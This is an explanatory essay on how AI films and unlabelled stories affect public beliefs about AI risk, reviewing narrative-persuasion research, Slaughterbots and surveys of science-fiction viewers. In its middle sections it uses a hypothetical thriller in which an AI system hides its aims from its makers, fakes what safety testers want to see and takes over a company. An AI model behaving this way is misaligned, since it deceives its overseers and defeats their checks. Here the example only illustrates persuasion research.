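# How fiction and unlabelled narrative shape public perception of AI risk

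## What does it mean for a story to persuade without saying so?

Narrative persuasion is a change in people's beliefs, feelings or intentions caused by a story instead of an argument. A narrative is an account, true or invented, of connected events that happen to particular characters. Psychologists, political scientists and communication researchers have studied narrative persuasion for decades, often using stories about health or prejudice against minorities. They began studying stories about artificial intelligence (AI) more recently, although films about thinking machines go back about a century.

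AI risk is the possibility of serious harm from AI systems, ranging from harms that already happen, such as biased decisions and fraud, to human extinction. The risk of extinction, or of humans permanently losing control over the future, is called existential risk. Most people will never read a technical argument about any of this, but many have seen *The Terminator* (1984), in which a defence computer called Skynet decides to exterminate humanity, or *The Matrix* (1999), in which machines keep people inside a simulated world and draw energy from their bodies. Neither film makes an explicit claim about real computers, but viewers may still draw conclusions about them.

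### What films about AI contain

In *AI movies may be less dystopian than we think* (Future of Being Human, 2026), Andrew Maynard classified about a third (32%) of 169 AI films as dystopian, although AI films have a reputation for being nearly all warnings. Maynard, who studies risk and emerging technology, sorted films from 1927 to 2026, covering 31 countries and 21 languages, by the kind of future each one shows. He counted a future as dystopian if humans live on in a much worse world that AI has helped to make worse. Another 22% of the films show "continuation", or ordinary life with AI added, and 12% show "protopia", a future that keeps improving without ever becoming perfect. The dystopian share has fallen over time. American films were the least dystopian among the five countries and regions Maynard compared.

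These numbers are rough. Maynard built the corpus with an AI assistant, Claude Code, calls the categories subjective, and says the work is not yet of publication quality. Films in which machines defeat or displace humanity fall under a separate heading, "supersession", so the share of films that end badly for people is presumably higher than 32%.

A count of titles also gives an obscure independent film the same weight as *The Matrix*. Maynard acknowledges this and expects a blockbuster to have far more influence. Valdivia Alonso's (2026) *Imagining AI futures in mainstream cinema* instead examines only nine films, each with at least 200,000 votes on IMDb, and links the live-action dystopias among them to pessimistic ideas about technology. So it's possible that most AI films aren't dystopian but most of the ones people have watched are bleak. Stat Significant's *How Often is AI Depicted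 in Movies* used a trained model to search over 24,000 Wikipedia plot summaries for AI characters and found them in nearly 15% of mainstream films this decade.

### Three meanings of "unlabelled"

An unlabelled narrative is a story that conveys a view on an issue without declaring an aim to persuade, or without naming a sponsor who has that aim. This definition covers three situations that look the same to the audience.

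In the simplest case, nobody is trying to persuade anyone. The writer wants to frighten or amuse people and sell tickets, and any effect on opinion is a by-product. Rahmani, Montano and colleagues (2025), in *The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment*, call such works "entertainment-first". Audiences can still find a message in them. On NPR's *Cineplexity* in September 2026, in a discussion of recent warnings from AI company insiders, the radio host Scott Detrow said James Cameron's *Terminator* films feel like important real-life warnings about handing too much power to AI. Detrow's reaction doesn't depend on what Cameron wanted audiences to believe.

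Other storytellers do want to change minds but don't say so in the story. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI and other technologies, has helped run a contest for television scripts that show fair and equitable uses of AI. Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* describes the first round's winning entry, in which a once-in-a-generation murder shakes a town where AI serves every resident equally. Anyone who looks up the contest can learn what the organisers hope for, but a viewer who came across the finished programme would see only a murder story set in an unusually well-run town. The example also shows that unlabelled persuasion about AI need not be scary. The institute's Emilia Javorsky complained that every early article about its work on AI risk had a Terminator in it, and the contest is partly an attempt to give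 people other images of AI.

A concealed sponsor is a different problem, because the audience doesn't know who paid for the story. A company with a stake in AI policy might pay for a film and stay out of the credits. The screenwriter may be sincere or have no opinion on the policy, but the company is using the film to persuade. Payments also leave records that a journalist can find, whereas a writer's private purpose may never be known.

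The best available evidence suggests that a story's effect on its audience doesn't depend much on whether its maker set out to persuade. Rahmani and colleagues pooled 77 experiments on films, television and radio dramas, and compared works made primarily to entertain with "education-first" works, which researchers, charities or governments had designed to shift opinion or behaviour. The education-first works included a television series against HIV stigma in Nigeria and a radio drama for ethnic reconciliation in Rwanda. They found no significant difference in effect between the two groups, but the comparison doesn't show what happens when the audience knows the maker's aim.

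### A story that declares its purpose: *Slaughterbots*

The short film *Slaughterbots* (2017) is a good contrast because it has actors and a plot, but its purpose is clear. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, wanted a treaty against autonomous weapons, which pick out and kill people without a human decision. In an interview for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Russell told Crowder (2017) about meeting a very senior US defence official. The official had consulted experts and was happy to report that there was no risk of such weapons taking over the world like Skynet. Russell was instead worried that, without the need for human pilots, an attacker could launch as many of these weapons as they liked, which would turn a cheap drone into a weapon of mass destruction. The official's idea of the danger came from Hollywood and was wrong, so Russell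 responded with a more realistic piece of fiction.

Russell wrote a one-page outline, a production company turned it into a script that kept little of the original, and the Future of Life Institute paid for the film. It runs for just under eight minutes and opens as a fake product launch, where a chief executive shows off a palm-sized drone that recognises faces, dodges capture and blows a hole in a mannequin's skull. Unknown attackers then get hold of the technology and use it on politicians and student activists. At the end the drama stops, and Russell appears in person to warn that the technology already exists and that time to act is running out.

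*Slaughterbots* is explicit persuasion, a message that openly argues for a conclusion, in the form of a story. *AI Researchers Create Video to Call for Autonomous Weapons Ban at UN* (Cussins, 2017) announced the film on the institute's website, described it as fictitious and stated its purpose in the headline. Russell presented the film in Geneva at an event during United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. When the institute released a sequel four years later, *Special Newsletter* (Jones, 2021) asked readers to sign an Amnesty International petition and backed a new treaty.

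In practice, a film that declares its purpose can still reach some viewers as an unlabelled narrative. Russell's appeal in *Slaughterbots* comes only after seven minutes of drama, so a person who saw a clip of the product launch on social media would have missed it. Future of Life Institute's *Slaughterbots Sequel Warns of Widespread Proliferation of Lethal AI Unless UN Acts* (2021) puts the original film's views at over 70 million, and probably not all of those viewers stayed to the end. A declared purpose also doesn't make a story a good argument. In an op-ed that the think tank CNAS (2017) excerpted, the defence analyst Paul Scharre wrote that the film "fails miserably" as a substantive case for a ban, and that its slick production helps to gloss over leaps of logic. Viewers who know what the filmmakers want can still become absorbed in the story, which psychologists call transportation.

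### Which views do researchers measure?

"The film changed people's minds about AI" could mean several things, and studies differ in which they measure. The main ones are changes in how likely people think the harm is, how much they worry about it, whether they want the government to regulate AI, and whether they intend to do anything themselves. Researchers also ask about priority, or how important people think the problem is compared with others.

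Studies of how people see AI risk measure different things. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, asked for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, if companies carry on largely unimpeded. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 people in seven countries to place AI on a seven-point scale from "always an opportunity" to "always a risk", and asked separately how far they agreed that AI requires regulation. The experiment in *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* measured people's concern before and after they read a short story about an AI harm. A rise in concern doesn't establish that the readers now think the harm is more probable, or that they want new laws.

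Sjöberg (1998), in *Worry and Risk Perception*, found only a weak correlation between how much people worry about a hazard and how risky they judge that same hazard to be. Sjöberg's explanation is that rating a risk is an intellectual judgement while worry is an emotional reaction. By contrast, *Determinants of priority for risk reduction*, a survey of 122 risk experts and 150 other people, reports that probability judgements had a large influence on worry, and that worry largely explained how much people wanted action. If the same is true for AI, a story that makes disaster seem more likely should eventually raise demand for action as well, though the effect could weaken at each of the two steps.

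*The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence*, a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier studies) on health messages, links beliefs and attitudes mainly to thinking, and intentions more closely to emotion. It also links stories to emotion. If this is right, a story could make someone more inclined to act on a danger without much changing their estimate of it.

Sometimes a survey shows little change because most people already agreed before it began. Kestin and Soares surveyed 89 people before and after a public event at Harvard where Soares, who heads an organisation that warns of extinction from AI, argued the case openly. The median estimate of the probability of catastrophe rose from 50% to 70%. The share who agreed that the risk should be a global priority had little room to rise, and went from 93% to 96%, but the share who agreed *strongly* went from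 73% to 85%. A researcher who looked only at overall agreement would have concluded that the event had almost no effect.

Support for regulation could run into the same ceiling, since Lundgren and Tallberg found it was strong in all seven countries. People who saw AI as riskier supported regulation more, but this compares different people at one moment, so it can't show that a person whose fear rises will change their mind about the law. Asking people to choose between specific rules may be more revealing. When respondents were given pairs of proposed rules, they picked the ones meant to protect safety 12 percentage points more often than the ones meant to promote innovation, and the preference was stronger among those who saw AI as risky. A film might shift those choices while barely changing overall support for regulation.

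Priority is different again, because it depends on what else people worry about. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) cites polls in which around 60% of the public say they are concerned about losing control of AI. Yet the public also considers a catastrophe unlikely, and ranks AI below problems such as war, climate change and unemployment. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues work for advocacy and communications groups and want campaigners to talk less about extinction, so this finding suits their argument. It is still plausible, because people can worry about AI and worry more about other things, such as paying the rent.

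### How large is an effect?

Studies use different questions and scales, so researchers convert their results to a common measure called an effect size. Two kinds of effect size appear often in this field.

The correlation, r, runs from −1 to 1. In an experiment on stories, it measures how closely people's answers are related to whether they read the story, and zero means no relation. The standardised difference, d, is the readers' average score minus the non-readers', divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much people's scores ordinarily vary. If answers about worry on a seven-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, then d = 0.35 means the readers averaged about half a point higher.

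Braddock and Dillard (2016), in *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives*, pooled 37 results on beliefs, from 7,376 people, and found r = 0.17. With readers and non-readers in equal numbers (an assumption that Quantargo's *d_to_r*, a guide to statistical software, spells out), the conversion is

d = 2r / √(1 − r²) = 0.34 / √(1 − 0.0289) ≈ 0.35.

That number still means little to most people. Liu, Carlson and Kelley (2019) recommend converting it to the probability that a randomly chosen reader scores higher than a randomly chosen non-reader. They point to evidence that people find this easier to understand. Quantargo's *d_to_common_language* gives the formula as Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, assuming both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width. For d = 0.35, the probability is about 60%. If the story had no effect, it would be 50%.

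This does not mean that the story persuaded 60% of its readers. The two bell curves overlap by about 86%, so many people who didn't read the story will score higher than many who did. An effect of this size would be hard to notice in any one person, but it could matter a good deal across an audience of millions.

The abstract of *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives* gives r for four outcomes, and the same two steps turn each into a probability:

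| Outcome | r | d | How often a random reader scores above a random non-reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 0.17 | 0.35 | 60% |
| Attitudes | 0.19 | 0.39 | 61% |
| Intentions | 0.17 | 0.35 | 60% |
| Behaviours | 0.23 | 0.47 | 63% |

The figure for behaviour in the bottom row rests on only five results from 978 people, so it doesn't prove that stories change what people do more than what they think. In Rahmani and colleagues' newer and larger collection, stories moved behaviour least, by 0.21 standard deviations, compared with 0.32 for beliefs, 0.30 for intentions and 0.28 for attitudes. Their estimates for priority were positive but not statistically significant, because few experiments had measured it.

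## How can a story change a belief it never argues for?

*The Extended Transportation-Imagery Model* (van Laer, de Ruyter and colleagues, 2014) treats persuasion by stories as a process separate from persuasion by argument, in which people change their minds without carefully evaluating anything. Until about 2000, psychologists who studied persuasion mostly studied arguments. In their best-known theory, the elaboration likelihood model, people weigh a message's arguments if they are able and motivated to think about it, and otherwise rely on shortcuts, such as whether the speaker seems to be an expert. Neither process describes a person watching a film very well.

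A thriller might show an AI system that hides its aims from its makers. The system works out what its safety testers want to see and shows them that. An engineer notices a problem, managers dismiss the warning, and by the end the system controls the company. Nobody in the film claims that real AI systems could do this. Four theories could explain why a viewer might come away believing it anyway.

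### Getting lost in a story

Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, attributed such changes to transportation, in which a person's attention, imagination and feelings are all focused on the story. They suggested three ways it could change beliefs. Absorbed people are less likely to dispute what they read. Imagined events can also come to resemble personal experience, which strongly influences attitudes. And readers who get attached to the characters care more about what those characters go through and believe. A viewer absorbed in the AI thriller wouldn't stop to ask whether a real system could fake its test results. They might later recall the scene much like something they had seen happen, and they would share the engineer's alarm at the faked results.

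Green and Brock measured transportation with a questionnaire of 15 statements. One is about being mentally involved in the story, and another, scored in reverse, is about letting one's mind wander. Readers rate each statement on a seven-point scale, so totals run from 15 to 105. The main test story, "Murder at the Mall", came from a true account in Sherwin Nuland's book *How We Die*. A student takes her little sister Katie to a shopping mall, where a psychiatric patient stabs Katie to death. To check that scores differed between stories, Green and Brock wrote a version of the same length in which a clown blowing bubbles makes Katie giggle instead. Scores averaged 62 for this version and 74 for the murder story.

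In the first experiment, 97 students read the murder story and then answered questions about how common stabbings are, how much freedom psychiatric patients should have, and whether people get what they deserve. The story makes no explicit claim about any of this. Readers who scored above the median for transportation thought stabbings were about 0.4 standard deviations more common than the other readers did. They also favoured tighter restrictions on psychiatric patients, but that difference was not quite statistically significant. When Green and Brock combined this experiment with two more, the more absorbed readers' beliefs were significantly closer to the story on every measure.

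It isn't always obvious which beliefs a story supports. Absorbed readers were more likely to agree that crime doesn't pay, presumably because the killer gained nothing, yet they also saw the world as less just. Similarly, one viewer of the AI thriller might conclude that AI systems can deceive their makers, and another that managers ignore warnings. In *Persuasion via Story-Telling with Melanie Green*, Green told the podcast host Andy Luttrell that researchers try to pick stories with a clear message, but a handful of readers sometimes still take something totally different from them.

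Green and Brock also varied how the text was labelled, telling some students it was a newspaper report and others that it was a short story from a fiction magazine. In the third experiment, they told a further group that it was a doctor's dream, published by a conference on dreams. The label had no effect on transportation and no consistent effect on beliefs. However, about a third of the readers in that experiment later got the story's truth status wrong, and a label can have little effect on readers who don't remember it. So in a fourth experiment, with a different story, readers had to mark whether it was fact or fiction before they started. Over 90% still knew afterwards, and the label again made no detectable difference.

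A notice that the AI thriller is fiction would therefore probably do little to weaken its influence. The evidence isn't a perfect match, because "Murder at the Mall" could pass for either fact or fiction and a film about a scheming computer may not. Viewers would also learn from the notice only that the events didn't happen. A warning that somebody wants to change their minds could call up their persuasion knowledge, which is what they know about persuaders' motives and tactics.

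### Does being absorbed cause the belief?

In the first three experiments, transportation and belief are only correlated, because Green and Brock sorted readers by how absorbed they happened to be. The belief could have come first, since someone who already distrusts AI companies may find the thriller more gripping. Green and Brock checked for this with 50 students whose beliefs they had recorded five to nine weeks before the reading. Those earlier beliefs didn't predict how absorbed the students became, and the more absorbed students changed their answers more on two of the topics.

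That makes reverse causation less likely, but something else could still produce both the absorption and the belief. One candidate is personality. In *Transportation and need for affect in narrative persuasion*, Appel and Richter (2010) expected people who seek out emotions to be both more absorbed by stories and more persuaded by them. Another candidate is how realistic the story seems. Among the 152 students in *Transportation Into Narrative Worlds* (Green, 2004), those who found the story more realistic were also more absorbed in it. A viewer who finds AI deception plausible could therefore be more absorbed in the thriller and more likely to agree with it, even if the absorption has no effect on the belief.

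To settle the question, researchers have to make some people more absorbed than others, which proved hard. Green and Brock asked some readers to immerse themselves like an actor preparing for a role, and others to look for words too difficult for a fourth grader (aged nine or ten). With "Murder at the Mall", neither instruction reliably changed transportation. Several of the readers looking for difficult words said they got too caught up in the story to do the task.

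The fourth experiment used a less gripping story, about a starving boy and his dog stranded on an ice floe who refuse to harm each other. This time, word-hunting lowered transportation from 64 to 59. Agreement with beliefs that fit the story (for example, that people should lay down their lives for their best friend) fell from 4.86 to 4.65 on a seven-point scale. Students who hadn't read the story averaged 4.50.

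This is the best evidence in the paper that transportation changes beliefs, but looking for difficult words could reduce understanding as well as absorption. Readers given this task did remember slightly less of the story. When Green and Brock adjusted for this using a true-or-false memory test, the difference in beliefs was no longer significant (p = 0.10), but it remained significant when they used another measure of comprehension (p = 0.04).

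### What happens to the viewer's objections?

If absorption in a story does change beliefs, a common explanation is that it stops people from counterarguing, or thinking of objections. Michael Slater and Donna Rouner made this the centre of their extended elaboration likelihood model in 2002. As Rahmani and colleagues summarise the idea, people think of rebuttals when they know they are facing an argument and are focused on judging it, and this awareness fades when a story absorbs them. In the original model, people think harder about topics that affect them personally. Slater and Rouner replaced personal relevance with interest in the plot and identification with the characters.

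The theory implies that a viewer who would have picked apart an essay on deceptive AI is too busy wondering whether the engineer will reach the server room in time to pick apart the same claim in a film. It also implies that a clumsy speech about AI safety halfway through the film would backfire, because it would remind the viewer that there is a claim to judge.

Green and Brock tested part of this in their second experiment by asking 69 students to go back through "Murder at the Mall" and circle anything that seemed false. The more absorbed readers circled about 4 passages on average, while the less absorbed readers circled more than 10. That fits the theory, but readers who keep noticing false passages will also find it hard to stay absorbed. Students who enjoy thinking, who might be expected to be more critical, circled no more passages than anyone else.

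The students did the circling after they had finished reading, so it doesn't show what they were thinking as they read. When Green and Brock asked students to list those thoughts, the students wrote things like "Horrifying", which didn't count for or against any belief. Perhaps absorbed readers never think of any objections, rather than suppressing them.

Emily Moyer-Gusé's entertainment overcoming resistance model (2008) also covers other kinds of resistance. It concerns dramas with a deliberate message, often about health, that the intended viewers may not want to hear. These viewers might avoid the subject, argue back, or assume the danger applies only to other people. They might also resent being told what to do, which psychologists call reactance.

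The model links each of these to features of stories that could weaken it. People who would never attend a lecture on AI risk may still watch an enjoyable thriller. The plot makes the persuasive purpose less obvious, so viewers are less likely to resent it. Viewers who identify with the engineer are less inclined to argue, and those who feel similar to the engineer may start to feel vulnerable too.

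If Moyer-Gusé is right, the thriller loses much of its advantage once it starts to feel like a campaign. *Slaughterbots* places Russell's appeal after the drama. By this reasoning, that is the right order, because viewers who don't already know the film's purpose have no reason to resist its message until the story is over.

### Learning false facts from fiction

So far the belief has been the theme of the story, but characters also make claims in passing. Suppose the engineer in the thriller mentions that a large AI system can copy itself onto any phone. This is false, but nobody in the film disputes it.

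Prentice, Gerrig and Bailis (1997), in *What readers bring to the processing of fictional texts*, gave students stories in which characters make unsupported and sometimes blatantly false claims. Students who read a story set at another university became more likely to accept the claims, but those who read one set at their own didn't. The researchers concluded that people tend to believe what they read in fiction unless they make an effort to disbelieve it, and that a familiar setting prompts that effort. Wheeler, Green and Brock (1999), in *Fictional narratives change beliefs*, ran three exact replications of the experiment. Readers again accepted the false claims, but the setting made no difference. The basic effect therefore looks solid, but familiarity may not protect readers.

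Marsh, Meade and Roediger (2003), in *Learning Facts From Fiction*, had people read short stories and then take a general knowledge test. People used information from the stories in their answers, whether or not it was correct, and did so more if they had read the stories repeatedly. They knew they were doing this, but reading the stories also made them more likely to believe that they had known the answers before the experiment, even when the answers were errors that people rarely make otherwise. Warnings may not help much. When Marsh and Fazio (2006), in *Learning errors from fiction*, told students that the stories contained errors, the students relied on the stories just as much.

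The original elaboration likelihood model predicts that a story's effect on beliefs will fade, because readers haven't thought hard about its claims. Appel and Richter (2007), in *Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time*, tested whether the effect grows instead. Of their 81 participants in Cologne, 23 read an unrelated story for comparison, and the rest read a 19-page story about a student's kidnapping. The kidnapping story contained eight true claims and eight false ones, such as that exercise weakens the heart and lungs. A second version reversed each claim, so that some readers saw the true form and others saw the false one. Half of the participants rated their agreement with the claims the same day, and the other half did so about two weeks later.

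People who had read false claims endorsed the truth 0.34 points less than the comparison group on the same day and 0.61 points less after two weeks, on a nine-point scale. This growth in a message's influence over time is called a sleeper effect. Appel and Richter propose that people discount a claim at first because they know it comes from fiction, then forget its source sooner than the claim itself. Someone leaving the AI thriller might think "it's only a film", but two weeks later remember that AI systems can fake their test results and not where they heard it.

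The evidence for growth is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Going by the reported standard errors, the increase from 0.34 to 0.61 could well be chance. The statistically significant result is that the gap between true and false claims widened from 0.34 to 0.76 points, partly because readers agreed more with the *true* claims. Appel and Richter also didn't test whether their readers had forgotten the source, and *Memory of fictional information* (2023) argues that memory for sources alone can't explain how people keep fact and fiction apart. Across many experiments on films and broadcasts, Rahmani and colleagues found effects of similar size immediately and after a delay, so it is safer to expect a story's influence to last than to grow.

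### Cultivation

All of these experiments measured the effect of a few stories over a short time. Cultivation theory, which George Gerbner and colleagues developed from research on television, is about the slow effect of seeing similar stories for years. Its best-known prediction is that people who watch a lot of television, where violence is common, will come to see the world as more dangerous than it is. Appel and Richter cite many studies that link violence on television to viewers' fear of becoming victims.

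On this theory, a single AI thriller should barely change a viewer's beliefs, however gripping it is. But a viewer who has seen dozens of films about scheming machines may come to assume that advanced machines scheme. Marsh and colleagues found that repeated reading strengthens a story's effect, which is compatible with this theory, although rereading a story in a laboratory is very different from twenty years of science fiction.

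The prediction also depends on the stories being consistent with each other. Maynard's count suggests that AI films as a whole aren't, although the blockbusters might be. Researchers can't randomly assign people to decades of viewing, so they usually compare heavy viewers with light viewers, who may have differed to begin with.

### A viewer who already disagrees

The theories' predictions differ most clearly for a viewer who thinks the thriller's premise is nonsense, perhaps because they believe an AI system only ever does what its programmers tell it to.

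| Theory | Expected effect of the thriller on this viewer | What would count against the theory |
|---|---|---|
| Transportation | Belief shifts if the viewer becomes absorbed | An experiment raises absorption and beliefs don't move |
| Extended elaboration likelihood model | Belief shifts if the plot leaves no attention for objections | Absorbed sceptics raise as many objections as bored ones |
| Entertainment overcoming resistance model | Belief shifts unless the film feels like a campaign | Viewers who feel preached at change their minds just as much |
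| Cultivation | Almost none from one film, more from years of similar ones | Heavy viewers believe the same as light viewers who are otherwise alike |

Some evidence suggests that knowing a fact doesn't protect people from a story that gets it wrong. In *Creating illusions of knowledge* (2013), people answered general knowledge questions correctly, read stories that contained errors, and then gave the stories' wrong answers on a later test. This happened even with the answers they had been most confident about, and the effect was as large for facts they had known as for facts they hadn't. But these were isolated facts, which people have little reason to defend. A considered opinion about what AI systems can do is probably harder to change, and someone who repeats a wrong answer on a test may not have changed their mind about anything important.

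A sceptic also has to become absorbed in the story, and a premise that seems absurd could prevent this. Green, an Ohio State graduate, told Luttrell about reading a story set at the university that got the school colours wrong near the end, which "destroyed the story". An AI researcher could react the same way to a thriller full of technical mistakes. Yet *Effects of Narrative Transportation on Persuasion* (van Laer, de Ruyter and Wetzels, 2012) found that people who were familiar with a story's topic tended to be more transported, with a correlation of about 0.2. Expertise might therefore make a sceptic more or less absorbed in the thriller, depending on how well the film-makers did their research.

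## Do people who watch and read more stories about AI see its risks differently?

Cultivation theory predicts that people who have watched many films about dangerous machines will expect more danger from real ones. Surveys that test this by asking people what they watch and what they think of AI or robots have had mixed results. In one survey about robots, science fiction fans were friendlier towards them than other people were, and in another about AI in general, fans were no more hostile than anyone else.

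### Fans and non-fans

In *Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes Towards Them*, Riek, Adams and Robinson (2011) asked 287 people which of 12 films with robots as main characters they had seen, and gave them an 11-item questionnaire about negative attitudes towards robots. Those who had seen more of the films had less negative attitudes (r = −0.28), so the number of films seen accounts for about 8% of the variation in attitudes. Only *Bicentennial Man*, *Moon* and *Wall-E*, which all have likeable robots, were individually associated with significantly better attitudes, each with a correlation of about 0.12. Having seen *The Terminator* or *2001: A Space Odyssey* was not significantly associated with attitudes.

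These participants were far from typical. Riek and colleagues recruited 132 of them at a Secret Cinema screening of *Blade Runner* in London. People buy tickets to Secret Cinema events without knowing what the film is, and they come in costume. The other 155 participants volunteered online.

Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) used a much better sample in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*. They surveyed a nationally representative panel of 1,936 American adults in March 2020 and questioned 1,205 of them again about six months later. Respondents reported how often they watched science fiction shows and films, from less than a few times a month to nearly every day. The researchers measured support for AI on a scale from 0 to 4 by averaging answers about developing AI, funding research on it and banning it (with answers about a ban reverse-scored).

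The University of Delaware, where Brewer works, reported that 67% of frequent science fiction viewers wanted more done to develop AI, compared with 55% of people who don't watch science fiction. Those percentages don't account for other differences between the groups. When Brewer and colleagues adjusted for factors such as education, gender and how often people follow technology news, each step up in viewing was associated with only 0.04 points more support, which could easily be due to chance.

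Brewer's team also asked whether AI would benefit or harm society, and the University of Delaware reported that avid viewers were more likely to expect it to do good. This is another raw comparison. Someone can also expect AI to do good overall and still think it could end in catastrophe, as some AI researchers do. These surveys are therefore evidence that fans are no more opposed to AI than other people, but weaker evidence that they are no more afraid of it.

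Bo, Ma'rof and Zaremohzzabieh (2024) reviewed nine studies in *The Influence of Negative Stereotypes in Science Fiction and Fantasy* and reached the opposite conclusion, that negative portrayals significantly increase fear of AI. However, their review is weaker evidence than one good national survey. Their database searches used phrases such as "consequences of negative stereotypes", which will mostly find papers by people who already suspected harm. They also summarised the results in words and didn't pool effect sizes, so they couldn't estimate how large the supposed increase is.

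### Why a correlation isn't an effect

People choose what they watch, and Riek and colleagues point out that science fiction fans are probably already interested in technology, which would make them friendlier to robots whatever the films contained. This self-selection can also hide a real effect. If technology enthusiasts watch more science fiction and each film makes them slightly more nervous about AI, they could still end up more favourable towards it than everyone else, and a survey would not show the films' effect.

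Statistical adjustment only partly solves this. Researchers can adjust only for what they measured, and sometimes they adjust for too much. If science fiction gets people interested in technology news, and the news makes them like AI, then adjusting for news reading removes part of science fiction's effect.

Following the same people over time is better, because it shows whether fans change differently from non-fans. In Brewer and colleagues' panel, they didn't. Each step up in viewing predicted 0.02 points more support for AI six months later, with a standard error of 0.03. These figures suggest that, relative to the least frequent viewers, the most frequent might have moved anywhere from about 0.1 points against AI to 0.2 points in favour. That is good evidence against a large effect over six months, but we can learn little from it about cultivation, since someone who had watched science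 fiction for twenty years would have changed mostly before the first interview.

An average near zero could also hide effects that cancel out. Among people who regularly followed technology news, the model's predicted support for AI was 2.89 for science fiction fans and 2.30 for people who didn't watch it. But fans who regularly talked about technology with friends, family or colleagues had a predicted score of 1.77, compared with 2.65 for fans who never did. Brewer and colleagues suggest that the news, which mostly presented AI as progress, encouraged fans to take the friendly robots seriously and dismiss the menacing ones. They also suggest that scary films make better conversation. They had predicted the first pattern but explained the second only after seeing the result. All the interactions together raised the share of variation explained only from 48.5% to 49.3%, so they shouldn't carry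 much weight.

Then there is the trouble of measuring what people have watched. A tick next to *Metropolis* doesn't reveal whether the person saw it last week or in 1985, or whether they stayed awake. A question about "science fiction" in general counts *Star Trek*, with its helpful android, the same as *The Terminator*. People also misremember how often they watch things. Random errors of this kind make a correlation look smaller than it is, according to the formula

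observed r = true r × √(reliability of the viewing measure × reliability of the attitude measure),

where reliability is the share of the variation in answers that reflects real differences between people. Brewer and colleagues' attitude scale has a reliability of about 0.8. If the viewing question had a reliability of 0.5 (a guess, for illustration), a true correlation of 0.17 would show up as about 0.11.

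People who don't watch these films may still be influenced by them, which would make them a poor comparison group. For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students in Budapest. One said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." Others had picked up the idea of a machine takeover from friends or internet jokes. If a film reaches nearly everyone this way, comparing its viewers with everyone else will miss most of its influence, however well researchers measure viewing.

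### The "killer robots" experiment

People have argued most about the influence of science fiction in the case of autonomous weapons. Campaigners for a ban call them "killer robots", and critics accuse the campaigners of exploiting fears that came from the cinema. Duck of Minerva's *Beyond Robopocalypticism* (2013) quotes one such critic, Joshua Foust, who attributed much of the concern to *The Terminator*, *Battlestar Galactica* and *The Matrix*. ICDS (2018), an Estonian defence think tank, quotes Paul Scharre, the defence analyst who disliked *Slaughterbots*, asking whether anyone would fear these weapons if James Cameron had never made the Terminator films.

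Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tested this on a representative sample of 1,000 Americans. As they explain in Good Authority, a political science site for general readers, they showed people a list of hit films and series, several about killer robots, and asked which ones they had seen. Half got these questions before the ones about autonomous weapons, and half afterwards. Young and Carpenter also tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" changed people's answers.

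Across the whole sample, neither the label nor the reminder of the films made a significant difference. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons, and even more opposed if the film questions came first. But this held only for the most devoted fans.

The order of the questions matters because Young and Carpenter could randomise it. A plain survey can't separate the effect of the films from whatever made people watch them. With a random order, heavy viewers who got the film questions first should, on average, be just like those who got them last, with the same tastes, politics and interest in technology. The only systematic difference is that the first group has just been thinking about films. If that group is more opposed, thinking about films made it so, unless the difference is due to chance.

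This does not yet show that the films created the opposition. The experiment shows that fans draw on films when they think about these weapons, or perhaps that being reminded of their hobby makes them answer as they think a fan should. A smaller flaw in the design is that half of the sample answered questions about autonomous weapons just before going through the list of films, which could have helped them remember robot films in particular and changed who counted as a heavy viewer.

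With 500 people in each half, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.18 standard deviations, so a small effect of the reminder across the whole sample could have gone undetected. If devoted fans made up a tenth of the sample, there would be only about 50 in each half, and a difference among them would have to be about 0.56 standard deviations to have the same chance of being detected. Significant results from groups that small are often overestimates.

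The evidence about the label is firmer, because it doesn't depend on a small group. In an earlier survey, Carpenter found that people supported a "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots" no more than "a campaign to ban the use of fully autonomous weapons". So Foust's explanation looks wrong for most Americans, who seem to dislike the weapons under either name.

Heavy viewers were more opposed here, but Brewer and colleagues found no such pattern. The results most likely differ because the two studies asked about different things. A science fiction fan can be enthusiastic about AI and still not want it to decide whom to kill.

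### Asking people whether films influenced them

Other researchers have asked people directly whether fiction shaped their views. *Shaping Machines in Our Image* (Negi, Negi and colleagues, 2026) surveyed students at the Central University of Jammu in India. *A Survey of Beliefs and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Santos, Silva and colleagues, 2023) surveyed volunteers, some from Reddit forums about science fiction and AI. For *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence* (Bode, Huelss and colleagues, 2024), the polling company YouGov asked roughly 500 people each in France, India, Japan and the United States whether portrayals in popular culture had influenced their thinking on regulating AI weapons.

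| Study | Who answered | Who reported an influence |
|---|---|---|
| Santos and colleagues | 121 volunteers | 93% (13% said "extremely") |
| Vicsek and Pinter | 60 students in Budapest | 87% |
| Negi and colleagues | 151 students in Jammu | 67.5%, as a primary influence |
| Bode and colleagues | 510 Indians | 57% |
| Bode and colleagues | 511 Americans | 51% |
| Bode and colleagues | 508 French people | 39% |

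These percentages measure people's beliefs about what influenced them. To answer correctly, the students in Jammu would need to know what they would think of AI if they had never seen a film about it. They can't remember that, so they have to guess. "Yes" is a reasonable guess, since films about AI are famous and most people had little to do with AI until recently, but it reflects their beliefs about media influence in general as much as their own experience.

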